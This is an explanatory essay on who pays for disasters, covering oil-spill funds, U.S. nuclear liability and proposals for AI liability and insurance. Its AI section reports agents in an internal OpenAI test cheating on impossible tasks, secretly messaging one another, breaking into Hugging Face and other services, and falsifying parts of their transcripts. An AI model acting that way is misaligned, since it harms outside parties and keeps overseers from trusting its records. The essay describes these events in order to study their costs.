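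In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, and its oil polluted British and French beaches. While governments negotiated treaties on who should pay for such spills, the industry set up two voluntary schemes. Under TOVALOP, which began in 1969, tanker owners promised to pay for cleanups up to a limit. Under CRISTAL, which began in 1971, oil companies paid for damage above that limit, each in proportion to the oil it received.

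The schemes largely avoided free-riding. CRISTAL covered a cargo only if the tanker was enrolled in TOVALOP, so oil companies had a reason to hire enrolled tankers, and nearly all tankers were enrolled. The companies also expected governments to impose rules if the industry did nothing. Both schemes ended in 1997, when the treaties covered many more countries.

The treaties kept the same division of costs. The shipowner, normally through an insurer, pays up to a limit that rises with the ship's size. The 1992 Fund then pays until total compensation reaches about £208 million. A Supplementary Fund, which 34 countries have joined, raises the maximum to about $1 billion, but no spill has yet needed it. According to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the international funds have paid £823 million in compensation since 1978.

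Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year must contribute to the 1992 Fund. The charge per tonne is:

total to be raised ÷ total tonnes received in all member countries

IOPC Funds (2025) set out four charges due by March 2026, one for general expenses and three for particular spills. Together they come to about 2.4 pence a tonne, so a refinery that received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years owed about £236,000. That is roughly a third of a penny a barrel, far less than the American charge of 9 cents. The international system can charge so little because it raises money for a major spill after it happens instead of building up a large reserve. It bases each company's share on the oil it received in the year before the spill, so a company can't reduce its bill by importing less afterwards.

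When the claims are lower than expected, the contributors get the balance back. After the Nakhodka spill off Japan in 1997, they paid £78 million and later received £38.3 million. After the Erika spill off France in 1999, they paid £118 million and got back £51.2 million, but not until 2012 and 2014.

The charge on oil receivers is a working example of beneficiary pays, though an unusual one, because the receivers benefit from the tanker trade rather than from the protection of the beaches. It does little to prevent spills, since the receivers do not operate the ships and a refinery that hires only the safest tankers pays the same per tonne as one that hires the cheapest. It does ensure that someone pays when the polluter has disappeared.

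In one extreme example, the barge Gulfstream capsized off Tobago in February 2024 and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurance, and nobody has established who owned it. Authorities in Angola arrested the barge's tug, Solo Creed, that May, but it escaped in November and has not been recaptured. The 1992 Fund has charged its contributors £10 million for the spill and has paid many of the cleanup claims. Most of that money came from companies in other countries, such as refineries in India and Japan, that had nothing to do with the barge. They may have to pay for more spills like this, because a growing "dark fleet" of tankers sails without reliable insurance.

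Some shipowners have voluntarily agreed to pay a larger share. The owner of the Terranova, a small tanker that sank in Manila Bay in July 2024, was legally liable for only about £4.6 million. Under an industry agreement, the owner and its insurer will repay the 1992 Fund for compensation above that limit, up to about £20 million. Oil receivers bear the rest, and IOPC Funds expects claims to exceed £20 million.

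Compensation can be slow even when there is someone to pay it. By the end of 2025, 36,873 of the 40,842 claims from the Princess Empress, which sank off the Philippines in February 2023, had received a payment. But most of the Terranova's 41,516 claimants were still waiting, and in Rotterdam experts had yet to assess some of the largest claims from a 2018 spill. Someone has to work out what each fisher or port lost, which can only be done after the accident. An AI failure that disrupted thousands of small businesses would raise the same problem.

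### Countries that don't report their oil

The 1992 Fund relies on governments to report which companies received oil and how much. If a government sends no report, its companies normally get no invoice, and the other contributors pay slightly more. At the end of 2025, 30 member countries had reports missing, according to the IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026). The Dominican Republic had not completed one since 1999.

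Under a 2016 rule, the fund delays paying a government's own claims if the government's reports or its companies' payments are two or more years overdue. Fishers and hotel owners in the country still get their money. The delay applied to 16 countries at the end of 2025, but it is a weak threat to a government that does not expect a spill. Since 2023 the fund has also been able to estimate missing figures and send invoices based on them, which it first did in March 2025.

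The unreported oil probably costs the other contributors little. Estimates of it added only about 1.4 per cent to the reported tonnage for 2024, although they may not have covered every gap. Where governments do report, companies have paid 98 per cent of what they owe. Not all of the remaining problems are due to evasion; Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* reports that Iran has asked for leniency for countries that cannot pay because of sanctions.

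An international AI levy based on revenue or computing power would also need governments to report on their own companies, and some would have a reason not to. The rule on delayed payments is worth copying because it penalises the government while still compensating victims. An AI levy could take a long time to arrange. Governments agreed the current version of a similar fund for chemical spills in 2010, and the director of the IOPC Funds expects it to start in 2027.

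### Three layers of money for a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because a severe accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the risk. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability. The government promised up to $500 million on top of private insurance. Legislation in 1975 began to replace that promise with charges that the owners of other reactors would pay after an accident.

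The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers as they now stand:

1. Private insurance pays the first $500 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for this at about $1.5 million a year per site.
2. The operators of 95 reactors share the cost above that, up to $158 million for each reactor. A 5 per cent surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million, which brings the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion.
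3. Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that. The act does not specify where the money would come from.

Operators must accept liability for public damage. After a severe release, they must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

The insurance worked well in its largest test, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, although the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003. No accident has yet been costly enough to trigger the charge on other reactors.

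Constellation, a large reactor operator, reports in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2025 accounts, that its maximum share of the second layer is about $3.5 billion. That is the most that a sole owner of 21 reactors would owe. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, insurers would pay the first $500 million, and the remaining $9.5 billion would come to $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. Constellation would owe about $2.1 billion, whether the accident happened at one of its own plants or at a competitor's.

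The act limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year. Constellation would therefore pay about $520 million a year and, in this example, finish in the fifth year. The limit protects operators from a sudden bill, but because of it the two layers could supply only about $2.8 billion in the first year unless somebody advanced the rest.

Charging companies after an accident avoids holding a large idle balance, as the oil spill fund does, but it works only if the companies can still pay. Most reactor operators could keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere. If an AI disaster led governments to shut down similar models, every developer might lose its income when payment was due. A scheme for AI would therefore need to collect at least some of the money in advance or require developers to post a financial guarantee.

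### Whether the nuclear cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because operators do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The cap for a similar accident at one American site would be $47.8 billion, about half as much.

The cap is a subsidy, but its size depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody knows. If an accident at one reactor did $100 billion of damage, $83.7 billion would be above the cap. At a chance of 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, the expected uncovered damage is about $840,000 a year for each reactor, or roughly 10 cents per megawatt-hour. At 1 in 10,000, it is about $8.4 million, or $1 per megawatt-hour. Even the higher figure looks modest, since wholesale electricity usually sells for tens of dollars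 per megawatt-hour. Yet the industry regards the cap as essential for building any new reactor, which suggests that investors fear ruin much more than these averages imply.

Supporters, including the American Nuclear Society in its *Position Statement #54*, reply that the act makes money readily available and lets a single federal court handle the claims. The society also says that the cost to taxpayers has been minimal. That is true so far, but it doesn't show that the cost would stay minimal after a more serious accident.

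A better defence of the cap is that abolishing it would not produce the missing money. Japanese law put no limit on the liability of Fukushima's operator, but the government still had to step in because the company could not pay. Congress could keep the cap and remove much of the subsidy by charging operators a yearly fee for the risk that the public carries above the cap.

Reactors under 100 megawatts are exempt from the shared charge, and their liability limit is only $560 million. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, which could generate 462 megawatts in total and owe nothing after an accident elsewhere. A single insurance policy of at most $74 million would cover all six reactors, and the federal government would pay for further damage up to the limit. AI laws that apply only to models above a certain size could create a similar incentive to stay just below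 the threshold.

### Whether operators watch one another

Every operator would pay for a severe accident at any plant, so each has a reason to care how the others run theirs. American operators inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in 1979, but it is less clear that they do so because of the shared charge.

The charge gives an operator only a small financial incentive to watch the others. If each of the 74 reactors that Constellation does not own had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that used up the whole second layer, Constellation's expected cost would be about $2.6 million a year. That might justify paying for some inspections, but it is far less than the company would lose if a frightened public demanded the closure of its own reactors. The timing also suggests that operators feared a public reaction, because they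 set up the institute within months of Three Mile Island, four years after Congress had approved the shared charge.

Sharing the cost also weakens each operator's incentive to prevent its own accidents. In the $10 billion example, a company whose only reactor caused the accident would pay $100 million, or 1 per cent of the public's losses. It would also lose the reactor, which is a strong reason to be careful, but the size of that loss depends little on how much harm the public suffers.

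The industry's mutual insurer, NEIL, probably gives operators a more noticeable reason to care about one another's safety. Its members own it, and it covers damage to the plants themselves. It can return money to members when claims are low, and Constellation expected to receive $114 million for 2025. It can also demand extra premiums after heavy losses, though it never has. An operator is more likely to notice a yearly payment that depends partly on other members' claims than a charge that nobody has had to pay.

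Some proposals would make AI developers share liability in a similar way. Developers would find it harder to monitor one another than nuclear operators do, because a developer could lose its lead if a rival's engineer saw how it trains a model. Nuclear operators seldom lose customers when a visiting engineer learns how they run a plant. AI developers that shared the cost of accidents would probably have to send an independent inspector rather than their own engineers, and agree beforehand on what the inspector could tell them.

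## Who pays when an AI system causes an incident

AI has nothing like the oil spill fund or the nuclear operators' shared liability. After OpenAI's models attacked another company in July 2026, each organisation involved seems to have covered most of its own costs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where programmers share AI models and data. On 8 July OpenAI began an internal test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, intending them to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

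OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a research prototype that the company did not plan to release. Willison (2026) adds that OpenAI had turned off the model's guardrails for the test. Few future incidents are likely to be this simple. No customer or criminal was involved, so it is unusually easy to identify who caused the harm. OpenAI was also rich, and on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it admitted that its models were responsible.

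### Who met each bill

The largest known cost is OpenAI's own investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by early August the investigation had used 3 million hours of computing time on specialised AI chips, much of it to run AI models that searched more than 7 billion log entries. Experts valued this computing time at $4 million if OpenAI used older chips and $15 million if it used newer ones, with about $7 million a reasonable guess. OpenAI may have taken the time from its existing research budget instead of spending extra cash, but that would still have been a cost because the chips could not do other research at the same time.

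OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what had happened (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face had its own outside forensic specialists, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Its analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

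| Cost | Who did the work | What is public about the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | OpenAI and Hugging Face | No figures |
| Hugging Face's losses | | No figure for the losses or for any compensation |
| OpenAI's investigation | OpenAI, with CrowdStrike and others | Computing time worth $4–15m; no figure for advisers' fees |
| Hugging Face's investigation | Hugging Face and forensic specialists | No figures |
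| Outside assessment | METR and Redwood Research | No fee to METR; OpenAI gave about $400,000 in free credits |
| Repair | Hugging Face and OpenAI | No figures |
| Public reports | OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR | No separate figures |

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and repairs, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI clearly paid to find out what its models had done, but neither company seems to have said whether it also paid for Hugging Face's staff time, specialists or lost business. The agents also got into accounts on four other services, whose costs are also unclear.

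OpenAI had its own reasons to spend generously. Forlini points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its handling of the incident would probably affect their price. A developer close to bankruptcy, or one that nobody had identified, would have had much less reason to spend the money.

The public reporting was voluntary too, and Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail. Two members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. However, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require developers to report serious events only when they happen outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents were in a structured test, so the bill might not have required a report on this attack. Other developers benefited from the disclosure. Anthropic searched its own records afterwards and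 found three unrelated cases of its models breaking into outside systems.

### What an independent inquiry costs

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own investigation and planned repairs, and could redact anything not already public. METR reported that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

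The inquiry was useful even on these terms. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scoring worked, whereas early accounts, including Willison's, had described it as an attempt to steal the test answers. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Such falsification will make future inquiries more expensive, because investigators will have to check the records before relying on them.

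METR took no payment from OpenAI but estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. It needed AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though it describes those agents as often unreliable. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. With cash instead of credits, METR could have paid for another company's model, if OpenAI had let it send the confidential transcripts there.

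The credits probably cost OpenAI much less than $400,000. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI earned a 70 per cent margin on its computing costs in late 2025. If that margin still applied, the credits cost OpenAI about $120,000.

In October 2026 METR estimated that a rigorous two-month inquiry would cost more than $10 million, at least 25 times the value of the credits. METR had announced in its August *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and it listed incident investigations among several uses for the money. Seven inquiries at $10 million each would use nearly all of it. Donors can therefore pay for an occasional thorough inquiry, but not for one after every serious incident while also supporting METR's other work.

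A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could easily afford a $10 million investigation, which would take 0.1 per cent of a year's sales. The developer should pay, but somebody else should choose the investigators and set the scope. A public fund could advance the money, since records may disappear while lawyers argue about the bill. Taxpayers fund America's air-crash investigators and could fund AI investigators too, but there is less reason to charge them when the responsible developer is known and solvent.

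Money alone would not make an inquiry independent. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected judgement calls during drafting. Legally requiring developers to admit investigators would remove much of that worry.

### Project Glasswing

Some of the cost arises before an incident. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. At the launch it promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

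Nobody has published the total cost of the repairs, so the share Anthropic covered is unknown. The credits mostly paid for finding flaws. When Anthropic announced the programme, programmers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found. Somebody still had to confirm each one was genuine, write a fix, test it, and persuade users to install it.

Suppose the programme found 10,000 genuine flaws, and each took a programmer 20 hours to repair at $100 an hour. The repairs would cost $20 million, and the $4 million in donations would cover a fifth of that. If 100,000 organisations then spent $1,000 each on installing the updates, the total would rise to $120 million and the donations would cover about 3 per cent. These figures are invented, but installing updates could plausibly cost more than writing them. Software companies pay to repair their own products,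 volunteers do some of the work on free software, and customers pay to install the updates.

Whether Anthropic should have paid more is debatable. It did not create the flaws, and the polluter-pays principle applies more clearly to the companies that sold the faulty software. But powerful hacking models make old flaws more dangerous, so everyone has to repair them sooner. Developers that sell such models should probably bear some of the cost of these faster repairs, particularly for free software, whose maintainers have no customers to charge. Anthropic also gained from the programme, since the credits introduced large organisations to a product they might later buy.

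### When there is nobody to charge

In the autumn of 2026, criminals used AI agents much more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attacks had risen markedly since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, though AI was probably not involved in all of the breaches.

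When an attacker uses an AI model in a cyberattack, most of the costs fall on the victims, who lose business and have to repair their systems, and on taxpayers, who fund the police and the cybersecurity agencies. If the model was a commercial one, its developer may be able to identify the attacker's account from its records and close it. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, usually has no such records and no way to withdraw the model. The victim may never learn which model the attacker used, in which case the whole loss becomes an orphan share, like the cost of cleaning up an unknown company's waste at a Superfund site.

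Making open-weight developers liable for every misuse would not recover much of this money, because some are in other countries or earn little from models they give away. Such liability could also discourage them from releasing models that help defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own computers to respond to OpenAI's agents, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A narrower rule could charge only developers that skip basic tests for dangerous abilities before they publish a model, though the victim would still have to identify the model.

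An industry levy could cover orphan losses without anyone having to trace each attack. Developers of commercial models would object that they were paying for harm done with somebody else's product, much as refineries in India paid to clean up oil from an uninsured barge off Tobago. Victims would also have less reason to protect themselves if they were all paid in full. The British agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. A fund might therefore pay for emergency help to hospitals and small organisations, and leave other losses to the victims and their insurers.

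### A loss larger than the developer

OpenAI could probably pay for the damage from the Hugging Face attack several times over. The proposals for AI liability matter most when the damage exceeds everything the developer owns.

Suppose a developer called Cedar has $5 billion available to pay claims. Each year it has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $20 billion of damage to strangers. A safety measure costing $40 million a year would reduce the chance to 1.5 per cent. This would prevent an average of $100 million of damage a year, so Cedar should adopt it.

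The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill in July 2026 that would make developers strictly liable, as the Superfund law does with polluters. A company in Hugging Face's position would then not have to prove carelessness, which is difficult when most of the evidence is in the developer's own records. Delangue told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents' logs "sounds like 101", but in a negligence case a court might need months of expert evidence to decide whether OpenAI's monitoring had fallen below a reasonable standard.

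Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win a case, but Cedar would still have only $5 billion to pay them. That covers a quarter of their losses, and less after legal costs. Cedar would also reject the safety measure, which costs $40 million. Because Cedar can lose at most $5 billion, cutting the risk by half a percentage point is worth only $25 million a year to it.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested a partial remedy in which courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, when the developer can still pay. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, since agents that can break into one company might also break into a hospital. But judges would have to estimate the damages from a disaster that did not happen, and developers would have a strong reason to hide their near misses. The law would need a heavier penalty for hiding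 a near miss, just as a company that spills oil in the United States loses its liability cap if it fails to report the spill.

Under joint liability, other developers could be liable for whatever Cedar can't pay. If four rivals shared the missing $15 billion equally, each would owe $3.75 billion and the victims would receive everything. The safety measure would then be worth $18.75 million a year to each rival. Cedar would spend $25 million on it, so a single rival could pay the remaining $15 million and still come out ahead. Each rival would prefer that another pay, and whichever paid would want proof that Cedar had adopted the measure. But the sum is small enough that a deal seems possible.

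The objection is that careful developers would pay for a careless one. That gives them a good reason to demand inspections and support strict rules, but it could also deter new companies or lead investors to prefer countries where developers don't pay for each other's accidents. The other developers might also be unable to pay if the accident frightened governments into shutting down their models.

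**Compulsory insurance.** Suppose the law made Cedar buy $10 billion of cover. Together with Cedar's own $5 billion, that would pay for three-quarters of the damage. An insurer that could verify the safety measure should cut Cedar's premium by $50 million a year, which is more than the measure costs. Cedar would still have its own $5 billion at risk, so the measure would also reduce its expected losses by $25 million a year, for a total benefit of $75 million a year.

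Insurance therefore gives Cedar the strongest incentive to be careful, if someone will sell it. Private insurers offer only $500 million of cover per American nuclear site, and they know far more about reactors than about frontier AI. With that much cover, the safety measure would reduce Cedar's premium by only $2.5 million, so Cedar would reject the measure.

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* expects insurance to reduce risk most for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, because companies face the least market pressure to prevent them. It suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophes instead of routine losses, with rules that encourage a specialist insurer or a mutual owned by the developers. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, since it would still bear the risk itself. A mutual could raise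 $10 billion if Cedar and its four rivals each promised $2 billion, but Cedar might be unable to pay its share after the accident.

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are almost none for severe AI accidents. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the American government have the most severe AI risks priced anyway, just as it already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would help legislators decide how much cover to demand. But a premium also depends on the probability of a disaster, and a detailed scenario can make a disaster seem more likely than it is without providing any evidence of that probability.

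A **standing response fund** financed by the 0.5 per cent levy in the earlier example would collect $2 billion over four years. It could start paying for repairs and emergency help within days, while a lawsuit might take years. Even if Cedar's $5 billion also went to the victims, they would still be $13 billion short. The fund would need 30 years of levies to save $15 billion or, before interest, to repay a loan of that size. A flat levy would also give Cedar no extra reason to adopt the safety measure.

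| Arrangement | Cedar pays | Others pay | Left unpaid | Yearly value of the safety measure to Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $5bn | $0 | $15bn | $25m |
| Joint liability | $5bn | $15bn, from four rivals | $0 | $25m, plus $75m to the rivals |
| $10bn of insurance | $5bn | $10bn, from the insurer | $5bn | $75m |
| Fund holding $2bn | $5bn | $2bn, from the fund | $13bn | $25m |

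Whatever is left unpaid falls on the victims, unless taxpayers step in.

These proposals would work better together. The insurer could pay the first $10 billion and Cedar the next $5 billion, which would leave each rival owing $1.25 billion instead of $3.75 billion. The response fund could advance the first $2 billion and recover it from the insurer. Strict liability would determine who owed what without a long argument about carelessness. Cedar would have good reason to adopt the safety measure, and its rivals would have some reason to check that it had.

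Even this combination might not cover a very large accident. If the accident did $200 billion of damage, each rival would owe more than $46 billion, and some would probably go bankrupt. The government would then have to pay or leave victims without compensation. If an accident killed a large part of the population, no fund could compensate for the loss, and money would help only if it had been spent on prevention.
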